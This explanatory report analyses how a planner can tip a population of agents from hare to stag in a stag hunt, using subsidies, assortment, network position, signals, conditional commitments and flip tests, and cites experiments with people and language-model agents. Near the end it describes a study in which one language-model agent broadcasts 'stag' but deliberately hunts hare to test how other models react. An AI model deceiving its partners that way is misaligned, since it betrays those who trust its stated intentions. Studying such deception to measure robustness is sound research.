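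- **The agents copy the player.** A player that contributes causes a share ρ of its neighbours to contribute too. With k neighbours, the critical R falls to (k + 1)/(ρk + 1), which in a group of five is 2.5 when a quarter of the neighbours are agents and 1.67 when half are.

The first two results don't carry over to the stag hunt, where the advantage of one action depends on how many others take it. Each committed cooperator makes stag more attractive to every player who might meet that cooperator. A player that controls its partners would make them hunt stag and then hunt stag too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

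The advantage of mirroring does carry over. Suppose a share m of an ordinary player's partners are agents that match its choice, and a share x of the other ordinary players hunt stag. Stag then pays 4m + 4(1 − m)x and hare pays 2 + (1 − m)x. Setting these equal gives the share of ordinary players that have to hunt stag before it pays:

| Share of programmed agents | They always hunt stag | They mirror their partner |
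|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 20% | 58% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 67% | 0% | 0% |

Mirroring agents also avoid the losses of committed ones. In an all-hare population, a committed cooperator earns 0 from each hare hunter, while a mirroring agent hunts hare too and earns 2. But mirroring agents don't start a shift to cooperation. A population with 40% mirrors and no ordinary stag hunters stays at all-hare, whereas committed cooperators at least give the others some stag hunting to respond to.

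The calculation assumes that a mirror knows its partner's choice when it makes its own. Hintze and Adami gave their agents the player's probability of cooperating. A real agent might have to copy its partner's previous move instead. A player that switched to stag would then earn nothing in the first round with a mirror and 4 in each later round, so switching would beat staying with hare only if the two met more than twice.

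### Matching like with like

Mirroring works because a player's own choice changes what its partners are likely to do. A planner can get the same effect without special agents by changing who meets whom. Let the assortment r be the extra probability of meeting someone who plays as you do. A stag hunter then meets another stag hunter with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a hare hunter meets a stag hunter with probability (1 − r)x. The average payoffs are

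- stag: 4r + 4(1 − r)x,
- hare: 2 + (1 − r)x.

They are equal at

x = (2 − 2r/(1 − r))/3.

These payoffs match those in the mirroring calculation, with r in place of m, so the last column of the table applies here too. The tipping point is one half at r = 0.2 and zero at r = 0.5. The formula has the same form as the one for a subsidy, (2 − s)/3. An assortment of 0.2 lowers the tipping point as much as a subsidy of 0.5, and an assortment of 0.5 lowers it as much as a subsidy of 2.

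Assortment above r = 0.5 removes the all-hare equilibrium, because a rare stag hunter then meets another one more than half the time and earns more than 2, which beats hunting hare. Assortment also lets cooperation survive more permanent defectors, since they meet each other more often. At r = 0.2, all the other agents can keep hunting stag with up to half the population defecting permanently, compared with a third without assortment.

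The planner has to be able to tell stag hunters from hare hunters, and hare hunters gain by joining the stag hunters, since they earn 3 there instead of 2. But once there, an agent earns 4 by hunting stag, so an agent that responds to payoffs has no reason to keep hunting hare, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would have a reason to keep defecting.

If a platform matches agents by what they did last round, an agent that has just switched to hunting stag will be paired with one that hunted hare last round and will probably do so again. The planner may therefore need to compensate the agent for that first loss, or let agents ask for a stag-hunting partner before they play.

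Changing who interacts with whom has increased cooperation among people, though in a public goods game rather than a stag hunt. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), 1,024 people played the game in 64 networks, some of which included bots that intervened in the players' choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% with these bots. Bots that played tit for tat, a form of mirroring, were less effective.

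### Neighbours and central positions

Agents that always meet the same few neighbours can stay clustered with their own kind, so local interaction produces assortment without a planner. Whether a cluster grows depends on what happens at its edge.

Suppose agents sit in a ring, each plays both neighbours, and each gives the best reply to what it saw in the last round. An agent at the edge of a stag cluster has one stag neighbour and one hare neighbour, so it sees 50% stag, which is below the tipping point of two thirds, and switches to hare. The cluster loses an agent at each end every round until it is gone. If the tipping point were below one half, the cluster would grow at both ends instead, and two adjacent stag hunters would convert the whole ring.

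Stephen Morris proved in 2000 that this limit is general. If an action's tipping point is above one half, best replies can't spread it from a finite group to everyone on an infinite network. Below one half, the change happens much faster with local interaction than in a well-mixed population, because a few neighboring agents switching by mistake are enough to start it. Glenn Ellison showed this for rings in 1993.

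On a ring, a planner can spread stag hunting by paying only the agents at the ends of a cluster of stag hunters. An agent with one stag and one hare neighbour earns 2 on average from stag and 2.5 from hare, so a subsidy of 0.6 per round is enough to make it hunt stag. In a ring of 100 that starts with two adjacent stag hunters, the planner pays two agents per round for 49 rounds, or about 0.59 per agent in the population. Bringing a well-mixed population to its tipping point with a subsidy of 2.5 costs 1.89 per agent. However, the ring scheme requires agents to understand the offer and respond at once, which the well-mixed scheme did not.

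Local interaction can also protect cooperation without spreading it. On a square grid that wraps around at the edges, an agent in a band of stag hunters two rows wide has three stag neighbours out of four. The band survives because this is more than the two thirds needed to make hunting stag the better choice. The hare hunters next to the band have only one stag neighbour each, so they keep hunting hare. If agents copy their highest-earning neighbour instead, the band grows, because a stag hunter in it earns 3 on average and a hare hunter beside it earns 2.25.

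Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, put committed agents on grids and on networks with a few long-range links. Ordinary agents adopted whatever most of their neighbours had been doing. Letting the committed agents swap places with neighbours lowered the share of committed agents needed to tip the population and sped up the change, and in many settings the new convention always won eventually. With a tipping point of two thirds instead of a bare majority, a moving agent would have a harder time, because it would leave its converts before they could support each other.

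Position matters more when some agents have many more contacts than others. One agent can sway a whole group if the outer members interact only with it, as a prosocial agent at the centre of a star network did in training. Suppose a population of 100 has ten hubs, each linked to nine outer agents and two other hubs. If the planner commits the ten hubs to hunting stag, all 90 outer agents switch, since each interacts only with a hub. The hubs can then go back to responding normally, because all their contacts now hunt stag. Committing one outer agent per hub instead converts nobody, because a hub switches only when at least eight of its 11 contacts hunt stag.

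A permanent defector in a hub keeps its nine outer agents hunting hare, so the planner has to check the hubs for permanent defectors before relying on them.

The network matters less if agents already lean towards stag. Ilami and Heydari's language-model agents solved their stag hunt almost regardless of who could observe whom, but the arrangement of links did matter in games with free riding or congestion. Separating a group into communities can protect defectors as well as cooperators. In those games, the worst of four ways to arrange 40 links was two communities joined by a narrow bridge, because it allowed harmful behaviour to settle in part of the group.

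### Growing from a cooperative core

A planner who can't commit enough agents to tip the whole population may be able to commit enough to tip a small part of it and then expand. Schweitzer and Behera (2012) simulated this with islands in *Optimal migration promotes the outbreak of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*. Each pair of agents on an island played a prisoner's dilemma four times, using either tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, or constant defection. The average payoffs per round make this a stag hunt. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when the types meet, the tit-for-tat player gets 0.75 and the defector gets 2. On an isolated island, the tipping point is 20% tit-for-tat players.

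Five of six islands started with defectors only, and the sixth had 32% tit-for-tat players, about 5% of the whole population. When 7% of each island's agents moved to other islands in every generation, all six ended up cooperating. With 40% tit-for-tat players on that island, migration had to be between 7% and 9.5% for this to work, and even with 100% it had to stay below about 15.5%. Faster migration brought in defectors more quickly than the island could convert them. With eight islands, one cooperative island could not convert the rest.

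Steady migration would not work in the running example. An all-stag island and an all-hare island of the same size can coexist if they exchange few agents. If more than about 9% of each island's agents change places per unit of time, the stag island collapses, because hare has the larger basin of attraction. A core with a tipping point above one half has to admit outsiders only in controlled batches.

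If every newcomer starts out hunting hare, an all-stag core stays above two thirds of the group as long as each batch of newcomers is smaller than half the core. A core of 10 can admit 4, wait for them to switch to stag, then admit 6, then 9, and so on, passing 1,000 agents after 12 batches. The same 10 agents placed among 990 hare hunters would be 1% of the population and would give up hunting stag. Batches right at the limit switch very slowly, so the group may grow faster with smaller ones.

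Growing from a core also saves money. Bringing a population from 1% to 80% stag with a subsidy of 2.5 costs 2.36 per agent. If the planner subsidises only a tenth of the population, kept apart from the rest, the cost is 0.24 per agent averaged over the whole population, and everyone else then joins in six batches without a subsidy.

In 2006, Roberto Weber tested the effect of group growth by having people play a weakest-link game. Groups that started large didn't coordinate efficiently, but groups that started small and grew slowly could stay efficient at the same sizes, as long as new members knew the group's history.

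The arithmetic of batches doesn't explain that success, because one low effort lowers the payoff for the whole group. Similarly, in Ilami and Heydari's ten-player game, a single newcomer who hunts hare ruins the hunt for the other nine. Newcomers to such a game have to hunt stag from their first round, so they need to expect a successful hunt before they have taken part in one.

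## Signals, shared information and conditional commitments

Newcomers will hunt stag from their first round if they believe that the others will, and the easiest way to create that belief is to tell them so. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Cheap talk doesn't change the payoffs, so the tipping point stays at two thirds. It can still move a population away from all-hare, because agents can use messages to hunt stag only with partners who are likely to do the same. Hare hunters can send the same messages, but agents can get around this with commitments that take effect only if enough others make them too.

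### How a costless signal undoes all-hare

Suppose everyone hunts hare and earns 2, and nobody uses a particular signal, such as a word or a badge. A few newcomers arrive who send the signal, hunt stag with any partner who also sends it, and hunt hare with everyone else.

- When a newcomer meets an established agent, both hunt hare and earn 2. The newcomer loses nothing, whereas a lone stag hunter would earn 0.
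- When two newcomers meet, both hunt stag and earn 4.

If newcomers make up a share y of the population, they earn 4y + 2(1 − y) = 2 + 2y on average, while established agents earn 2. Newcomers earn more at any share above zero, so the signal has no tipping point to cross and spreads until everyone hunts stag.

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, called this a secret handshake and argued that such newcomers can destroy any stable state that has a lower payoff than another stable state.

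The handshake costs the planner nothing, but it spreads slowly at first because the agents who use it rarely meet each other. Under replicator dynamics, a group that starts at 1% of the population needs about 46 units of time to reach 10%, and then 8 more to reach 99%. A group that starts at 0.1% needs about 500 units to reach 10%. A subsidy of 2.5 takes a population from 1% to 99% cooperation in about 7 units, at a cost of 4.6 per agent.

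Agents that work out best replies reach cooperation much faster. In a population of 100, one newcomer is enough, because anyone who copies its rule earns 4 instead of 2 when the two meet. Without signals, 67 agents have to switch to stag by mistake at the same time. The newcomer does have to start sending the signal and responding to it together, because neither has any effect without the other.

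In *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, Skyrms finds that costless signals greatly change the basins of attraction in the stag hunt, even though the information they carry may be short-lived. With the handshake, for example, while the signal is spreading, agents can use it to identify partners who will hunt stag. Once everyone sends it, it carries no information, but by then the population is hunting stag.

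Skyrms also finds that signals create new equilibria in which agents behave differently from one another. In the running example, suppose half the agents send one signal, half send another, and everyone hunts stag only with partners whose signal differs from their own. Each agent earns 4 half the time and 2 half the time, for an average of 3, and no agent can do better by changing its signal or its response. A population with signals can therefore get stuck with only half its pairs hunting stag.

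### When hare hunters send the signal too

A hare hunter can send the signal and then hunt hare anyway. It earns 3 instead of 2 when it meets an honest newcomer, who earns 0. Let y be the share of honest signallers in the population and f the share of fakers. The average payoffs are

- honest signaller: 2 + 2y − 2f,
- faker: 2 + y,
- agent that doesn't signal: 2.

Fakers do better than agents that don't signal whenever there are honest signallers to exploit. But honest signallers do better than fakers if y is more than 2f, that is, if more than two thirds of the signallers are honest. Fakers therefore bring back the tipping point, but only among the signallers. If 30 agents in a population of 1,000 send the signal, 21 honest ones are enough to start the transition. Without a signal, it would take 667 stag hunters.

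The handshake fails in a prisoner's dilemma. If hare against stag earns 5 and a share y of signallers are honest, a faker earns 2 + 3y, which is more than an honest signaller earns whatever the value of y. In the stag hunt, a faker among honest signallers earns 3 from each of them but would earn 4 by being honest.

Even so, a signal can stop working if hare hunters send it too. In an all-hare population, sending it doesn't affect payoffs, so hare hunters may start sending it by chance, and then newcomers who hunt stag can't tell whom to trust. They need a signal that hare hunters don't use. If every hare hunter sends the only available signal, staying silent can serve as the handshake. A larger set of signals makes it more likely that one is unused. In *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) find that cooperators benefit from having more signals.

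A slight preference for honesty would also help. If hare hunters say "hare" whenever lying gains them nothing, newcomers can use the word "stag" to signal that they will hunt stag. Demichelis and Weibull showed in 2008 that with such a preference, only the efficient outcome is evolutionarily stable. Heller (2014) disputes the cause of this result in *Language, Meaning, and Games*.

Another remedy is to use signals that are not worth faking. *Cheap Talk*, a chapter of Skyrms's book on the stag hunt, traces this idea to the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi. For example, an antelope's high leap is a reliable sign that it can outrun a predator. In the running example, a faker gains at most 1 per match from being believed and an honest signaller gains up to 2, so a signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 1.1 per match would make faking unprofitable but could still benefit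 honest signallers.

But newcomers would incur that cost even when they meet hare hunters, so they would earn 2 + 2y − 1.1, which is more than 2 only if they make up more than 55% of the population. Making the signal costly therefore makes it harder to fake but removes a free signal's ability to spread from a tiny group.

### Messages between people

The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that an agreement to hunt stag gives the players no information about what the others will do. A hare hunter gets a higher payoff if its partner hunts stag, so every player would want to say "stag" whatever they planned to do. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) reports that this argument persuaded Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance. The objection applies to the running example, where a hare hunter gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and 2 if its partner hunts hare. If a hare hunter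 got the same payoff in both cases, it would have no reason to lie.

The reply to Aumann's argument is that a player who expects to be believed does best to keep the promise, since hunting stag with a stag hunter yields a payoff of 4 and deserting yields 3. The economist Joseph Farrell thought that the promise may shape the action if players choose the message first, but that Aumann's argument is compelling if they have already chosen the action.

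Charness tested both orders with 162 students in Barcelona, who met random partners over ten rounds. In each pair, one player could send the other a written message about which action they intended to take. A shared stag paid 90, hare paid 80 against stag and 70 against hare, and the payoff for hunting stag alone varied:

| Payoff to a lone stag hunter | Tipping point | Stag choices without messages | Stag choices when the message came first |
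|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | 86% | 35% | 92% |
| 0 | 88% | 29% | 91% |

(The paper gives 5/6 as the tipping point of the middle game, but its payoffs imply 6/7.)

Senders promised stag in 315 of 330 cases and kept 94% of those promises. Receivers who believed them therefore earned more than they would have by hunting hare, even in the riskiest game. When everyone knew that senders had already chosen their action, a promise of stag led to stag only 52% of the time, below the tipping point of all three games. Results in that condition were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. A planner who adds a message stage should therefore put it before agents choose.

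Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message. Senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were to defect. This fits the incentives of that game, where a player gains by defecting after a promise that the other player believes. It also suggests that the students in the stag hunt weren't just keeping their word out of habit.

Two-way messages have had mixed results. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) used a game where hare always paid 800, a shared stag paid 1,000 and a lone stag hunter got nothing. Charness reports that both players hunted stag in 0% of cases without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages.

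In that game, a hare hunter doesn't care what its partner does, so nobody has a reason to lie. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) reran it alongside a version in which hare yielded 900 against stag and 700 against hare. When both players had announced stag, 96% of choices were stag in the original game but only 50% in the new one. Overall, messages raised stag choices in the new game from 19% to 42%, although 81% of messages were "stag".

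Clark and colleagues conclude that Aumann was right about such games, whereas Charness found that people mostly keep their promises in them. The results may differ because the incentive to lie was stronger in Clark and colleagues' game. There, a hare hunter earned 200 more if its partner hunted stag instead of hare, and a player whose partner hunted stag lost only 100 by hunting hare instead. Both amounts were 10 in Charness's games and are 1 in the running example. The studies also differed in who sent messages and who took part, so this explanation is uncertain.

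None of these studies started with a population that had settled on hare. They show that a promise can lead strangers to choose stag, but a promise may be less convincing to people who have seen many hunts fail.

### One-word messages between language models

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested cheap talk among four language models. Each model got 10 if all four hunted stag, 3 if it hunted hare, and nothing if it hunted stag and any of the others didn't. If each of the others independently hunts stag with probability q, stag is worth hunting when 10q³ is at least 3, so q has to be at least about 67%. In some games, each model could broadcast one word before choosing.

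| Group | Reported cooperation without messages | With one word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 48.3% |
| Two pairs of models from the same family | 52.2% | 50.0% |

The models quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they didn't name an action.

The size of the effect is hard to judge. In the groups with two pairs, messages raised the average total payoff from 17.9 to exactly 30, with no variation. Madmoun and Lahlou call this perfect coordination, and three rounds of successful stag hunting do pay 30, but then 100% of choices must have been stag, not the reported 50%. The analysis may have counted the messages as choices, which would cap the reported rate at 50% and mean that the four different models hunted stag about 97% of the time. However, the prompt mentions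 ten rounds, and ten rounds of hare also pay 30. Madmoun and Lahlou call the test a pilot study and don't state the number of games, so a planner should repeat the test before relying on its result.

Another experiment tested messages in a public goods game where players could pay to punish each other. When each contributed token returned only 0.4 to its owner, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128, because other players exploited and punished those who had signalled they would cooperate. When each token returned its full value, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%, and payoffs rose too. Messages raised payoffs when players lost nothing by keeping their promises, as in a stag hunt where the others also keep theirs.

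Experience of other games can lower a group's earnings. Madmoun and Lahlou had some groups of language models play two short prisoner's dilemmas and a short public goods game before a ten-round public goods game. After each short game, another language model wrote a strategic lesson, which they added to the players' prompts. These groups earned 153.6 on average in the ten-round game, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by groups without this preparation.

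The lessons seem to have caused the damage. Groups that played the same games but received neutral advice, such as being told to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1. The strategic lessons summarised games in which defecting was the best choice, and the players carried the expectation of defection into a game where cooperation could last. Players given these lessons expected betrayal in 62% of the reasoning that Madmoun and Lahlou examined, compared with less than 5% for players given neutral advice. Madmoun and Lahlou didn't repeat this test in a stag hunt, but the same pessimism would do harm there, because an agent that expects its partners to defect does better by hunting hare. Preparation that starts with games where cooperation succeeds might work better, though Madmoun and Lahlou didn't test it.

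### Letting agents see what others have done

An agent can also judge its partners by what they did before, without any messages. Ilami and Heydari tested ten copies of a small language model with between 0 and 90 links, each of which let one copy see another's past actions. Every copy always knew its own history and a summary of the group's last result. They ran 1,080 episodes of 20 rounds across six games, including tests of how to arrange and time the links.

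In the stag hunt, more links made no significant difference. With later rounds discounted, groups earned 2,082 on average with no links and 2,408 with all 90. Always hunting stag together would have earned 2,566 and always hunting hare 1,540, so even groups without links did much better than all-hare. A few bad runs probably explain the gap between the averages, since a typical run without links did slightly better than a typical run with all 90.

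This shows that agents already inclined to hunt stag don't need to watch each other, but not whether watching would help a population stuck on hare. The prompt told the agents that coordinating on stag would earn them far more, and all of them were copies of one model. Ilami and Heydari also required all ten agents to join because the model solved easier versions trivially.

In the other games, the agents reacted to what they saw, usually by imitating it. In a public goods game, where they tended to contribute little, letting every agent see all the others cut the group's earnings from 9,299 to 5,514. If every agent in a population hunts hare, they would see only hare hunters, so more visibility would probably reinforce hare hunting.

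Showing agents how many others hunt stag is most useful when that share is just above the tipping point. Suppose 75% of agents in the running example hunt stag. If each agent sees only five others, the tipping point is 87%, so the population slides back to hare. If the planner publishes the true share, everyone can see that stag has the higher payoff, and the population climbs to all-stag. At 60%, publishing the share would only show agents that hare has the higher payoff.

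Agents can also learn from experience whom to meet. Skyrms describes a model he built with Robin Pemantle in which agents start out meeting at random and then seek out partners who have brought them high payoffs. Stag hunters learn to meet other stag hunters, leaving hare hunters to meet each other. If agents occasionally copy whoever is doing best, and find partners faster than they change actions, the whole group gradually turns to stag. If they instead choose the best reply to their last partner's action, the group splits into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet. A record of successful hunts is hard to fake, unlike a message, but takes many meetings to build.

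### Signals that the whole group can see

Agents in a large population may not know who their partners are, but they can often see an aggregate, such as a price or a count. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum*, modelled groups that act on what most members signal. In their main example, groups of nine need five cooperators, and cooperation is worthwhile only in some conditions, such as when bacteria are starving. Every agent sees the conditions, sends a signal or stays silent, and then responds to what the majority did. The signals have no agreed meaning at the start.

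In simulated populations of 100, agents evolved a shared code, usually sending a signal when cooperation was needed and cooperating when most of the group had signalled. When cooperation was needed most of the time, they sometimes used silence as the call to cooperate instead, which avoided the payoff lost by signalling. The usual code dominated only if signalling reduced an agent's payoff by less than half as much as cooperating did. Signalling helped most in hunts that required the most cooperators, since signalling and cooperation both became more common as that number rose.

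The public total can also guide training. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies software agents that schedule household appliances. The households all prefer the same hours, which pushes up the price, and they would all pay less if they took turns. This isn't a stag hunt, but the repeated game also has a good equilibrium and a bad one.

Perera and colleagues gave an agent an extra training reward when it had given up something to cooperate and both its own cost and everyone else's were below average. Agents could tell when these conditions held from total demand and prices, without knowing anything about individual households. The reward led agents to take turns in simulations where they put little weight on the future and had mostly failed to do so. In one example, costs fell by about 25%.

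When only one of two groups used the scheme, both paid less than when neither used it, but the group that didn't use it sometimes saved more. Companies might therefore wait for others to adopt it first. The scheme also requires a developer who can change the agents' rewards, so a planner who can only publish information can't use it.

### Hunting stag only if enough others sign

David Hume, whom Skyrms quotes, thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand people could not. Each of the thousand would worry that the others might not do their part. A conditional commitment removes that worry because each person agrees to hunt stag only if enough others sign, and to hunt hare otherwise.

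With two agents, "enough others" means the partner. If both sign, both hunt stag. If only one signs, it hunts hare, as does an agent that refuses:

| | Partner signs | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **You sign** | 4 | 2 |
| **You refuse** | 2 | 2 |

Signing is never worse than refusing and hunting hare, and it is better if the partner also signs. If the partner refuses, the signer hunts hare and earns 3, even if the partner hunts stag. These payoffs are the same as those of the secret handshake without fakers, because the commitment binds everyone who signs.

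In a large population, agents may not know who their partner is. They can then use a quorum, under which all signers hunt stag with everyone once enough agents have signed. This is safe only if the quorum is at least as high as the tipping point. The table compares the payoffs from signing and refusing, assuming that those who refuse hunt hare:

| Share who sign | Stag only with other signers | Quorum of 50% | Quorum of 70% |
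|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | sign 2.8, refuse 2 | both 2 | both 2 |
| 60% | sign 3.2, refuse 2 | sign 2.4, refuse 2.6 | both 2 |
| 80% | sign 3.6, refuse 2 | sign 3.2, refuse 2.8 | sign 3.2, refuse 2.8 |

With a quorum of 50%, an agent might sign, find that 60% have signed, and earn less than those who refused. A quorum of 70% prevents this. Once it is met, agents who refused also do better by hunting stag, so the rest of the population follows and the commitment can expire.

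For a single hunt with a fixed number of hunters, the quorum should be the number of hunters required. In Ilami and Heydari's ten-player game, an agent that hunts stag without a commitment earns 12.6 on average if each of the other nine is 95% likely to hunt stag. If each of the nine is instead 95% likely to sign, an agent that signs earns 17.0 on average, because it hunts hare and earns 12 whenever somebody refuses. A newcomer can also sign before its first hunt, so it doesn't ruin any hunts while it learns.

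Conditional commitments also protect agents from a planner's mistakes. If a shared stag were worth 1.5, agents who knew this would not sign, but a subsidy of 2.5 would move them all to hunting stag, the worse outcome.

### Getting agents to sign

If nobody else signs, signing and refusing both pay 2, so a population can stay in all-hare out of indifference. The planner can break the tie with a refund bonus, for example by promising 0.1 to every signer if the quorum isn't met. Signing then pays 2.1 when the quorum fails, compared with 2 for refusing, and with a quorum of 70% it also pays more than refusing when the quorum is met. Unlike insurance, the bonus can be tiny because signers never take part in a failed hunt and so don't need to be compensated for one. The planner pays nothing if the quorum is met.

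The assurance contracts used in crowdfunding work the same way. In an experiment by Cason and colleagues, refund bonuses made projects more likely to succeed. Signing would probably work better in a stag hunt, because the students in the experiment could free-ride on a funded project, whereas an agent that refuses to hunt stag earns less than the signers once the quorum is met.

Agents that understand the rule can all sign in the first round, but simple learners need time to discover the benefits of signing. If signers hunt stag only with each other, signing spreads exactly as slowly as the secret handshake does. If the commitment requires a quorum, these learners see no benefit from signing until they reach it, so the planner has to pay the bonus until then.

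### What it takes to enforce a commitment

In a stag hunt, a commitment is partly self-enforcing. If both partners have signed and one hunts hare while the other hunts stag, the one hunting hare earns 3 instead of 4. In a prisoner's dilemma where a deserter earns 5 instead of 4, the planner needs a penalty of more than 1 for as long as the game lasts. The quorum version also fails in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent always earns more by refusing than by signing once the quorum takes effect.

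Even in a stag hunt, agents have to believe that the others will keep the commitment. If 10% of signers break it, the quorum has to be about 74% to keep the share of stag hunters above two thirds, and if 20% break it, the quorum has to be about 83%. Fake accounts raise the required quorum in the same way, since an operator could sign many times and then do nothing. The planner therefore needs a reliable count of signatures and a way to check that each belongs to a separate, active agent.

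A fine for signers who desert can strengthen the belief that signers will hunt stag. Unlike a general penalty on hunting hare, it applies only to agents that accepted it, and only after the quorum is met. But if the planner sometimes fines stag hunters by mistake, cautious agents may refuse to sign.

For software agents, which may not respond to fines, a platform can carry out the commitment. Each agent submits its conditional choice, and the platform counts the signatures and then plays stag or hare on each agent's behalf. No signer can desert, but the agents have to trust the platform with their moves.

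Agents could also learn to make their own contracts. Before a hunt, for example, two learners could each accept or reject a rule that anyone who deserts a stag hunter pays that hunter 2.5. If both accept, the payment is large enough to remove the all-hare equilibrium. Trying the rule doesn't lower the pair's average payoff, because the payment only moves from one to the other. With enough practice, they can learn that accepting leads to 4 each and rejecting to 2.

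Learning which rule to propose is harder. Baumann's planning agent seems to have failed to find the right transfer in a few runs. A developer who knows the payoffs can avoid this by offering the agents a ready-made contract.

The platform must also be able to collect the payment. An agent that can desert without paying keeps the full 3, so the platform has to take a deposit of at least 2.5 from each agent before the hunt starts and return it to those that hunt stag. Agents with nothing to deposit can't make a credible promise this way, so they need either a platform that plays for them or a partner who has hunted stag with them before.

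## Testing whether cooperation will hold

A population may hunt stag only while a planner pays agents, insures them or enforces their commitments, and go back to hare when the planner stops. The planner can test for this by withdrawing the support. If the population keeps hunting stag, it may still be so close to the tipping point that a few mistakes would send it back to hare. The planner can test for that by making some agents defect on purpose.

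### Withdrawing the support

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) ran a withdrawal test on pairs of learners in three games. They had the planning agent described earlier hand out rewards and punishments for 4,000 episodes, then turned it off and let the learners play another 4,000.

| Game | Mutual cooperation with the planning agent | After turning it off |
|---|---|---|
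| Stag hunt | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Chicken | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 98.7% | 0.48% |

The three games looked the same until the support ended. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports a similar collapse among ten simulated agents that shared a resource. Cooperation declined rapidly once the program switched off punishment at step 15.

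Withdrawal alone can miss a problem if the agents learn by copying each other. When everyone hunts stag, there is no hare hunter to copy, so the population would stay in all-stag even in a prisoner's dilemma. The test therefore also has to introduce some hare hunters. With 1% hare hunters and a payoff of 5 for hare against stag, the stag share would take about 1.6 units of time to fall to 95% and 4 units to fall to 50%, so a planner who looked only briefly could miss the decline.

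### Flipping agents to hare

The full test has four steps:

1. End all payments and penalties, tell the agents, and wait until the stag share is steady.
2. Switch a known number of agents to hare, for example 5 in 100.
3. Let them revise their choices like everyone else, and record the stag share until it recovers or collapses.
4. Repeat with more agents until the population doesn't recover.

The largest number of flips that the population survives measures the basin of attraction directly. The planner doesn't need to know the payoffs or the learning rule. In the running example, all-stag survives as long as no more than a third of the agents flip. For 100 agents under replicator dynamics:

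| Agents flipped | Stag share left | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | back to 99% after 2.7 units of time |
| 20 | 80% | back to 99% after 4.2 units |
| 30 | 70% | back to 99% after 6.6 units |
| 33 | 67% | back to 99% after 10.2 units |
| 34 | 66% | down to 1% after 7.9 units |

If each agent instead saw only five others, cooperation in the same population would survive only about 13 flips. Chance can affect the result near the boundary, so the planner should run each of the larger tests several times.

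The planner may be able to locate the boundary without crossing it. Under replicator dynamics, the logarithm of the ratio of stag hunters to hare hunters grows at a rate of 3x − 2, where x is the share of stag hunters. The rate is 0.7 at a 90% share and 0.4 at 80%, and a straight line through those two points reaches zero at 67%. Other learning rules may not give a straight line. A planner who tests closer to the boundary can keep a subsidy ready. If the share falls to 60%, a subsidy of 2.5 brings it back to 70% at a cost of about 0.29 per agent.

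If the agents are software, the planner can override their moves. But an agent whose learned behaviour hasn't changed will return to stag as soon as the override ends, so the override has to last long enough for the others to respond.

It also matters which agents flip. In the earlier network of ten hubs with nine outer agents each, holding one outer agent per hub at hare has no lasting effect, but holding the ten hubs at hare permanently moves the whole population to hare. Both tests flip 10% of the agents. A planner should test flipping the best-connected agents as well as random ones.

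El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested groups of four language models from different families in Madmoun and Lahlou's game, where each model broadcasts one word before choosing and a stag hunt succeeds only if all four join. They made one agent in each group broadcast "stag" but hunt hare in all five rounds. The other three chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. Without the deceptive agent, the rate fell only from 98% to 85%.

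Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare permanently in all 32 cases where another agent was the defector, but Qwen and Llama did so in only 5 of 28. The models that tended to switch earned 2.42 per round, while those that tended to keep hunting stag earned 0.45. The experiment measures how quickly cooperation breaks down in a hunt that needs everyone. It doesn't show whether cooperation would recover, because the defector never returned to stag.

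### How long cooperation is likely to last

The flip test gives the number of simultaneous mistakes that would end cooperation. If the planner also knows how often agents make mistakes, it can estimate how long cooperation will last. Suppose each of 100 agents slips independently in every round. The expected wait is one divided by the probability that enough of them slip at once:

| Slips needed at once | Wait if agents slip 10% of the time | Wait if they slip 5% of the time |
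|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 rounds | 9.5 million rounds |
| 25 | 76,000 rounds | 55 billion rounds |
| 30 | 41 million rounds | about 10¹⁵ rounds |
| 34 | 14 billion rounds | about 10¹⁹ rounds |

When mistakes are rare, the time before cooperation collapses grows roughly like 1/ε^m, where ε is the mistake rate and m is the number of mistakes needed to tip the population back to defection. A modest change in the size of cooperation's basin of attraction can alter m, and so determine whether cooperation lasts indefinitely or collapses quickly.

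These waiting times assume everyone can meet everyone. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that history largely determines what a big population plays when partners are matched at random, but rare mistakes may determine it when agents interact only with a few neighbours. In the running example, mistakes tend to push the population toward hare, so all-stag can break down much sooner when interaction is local.

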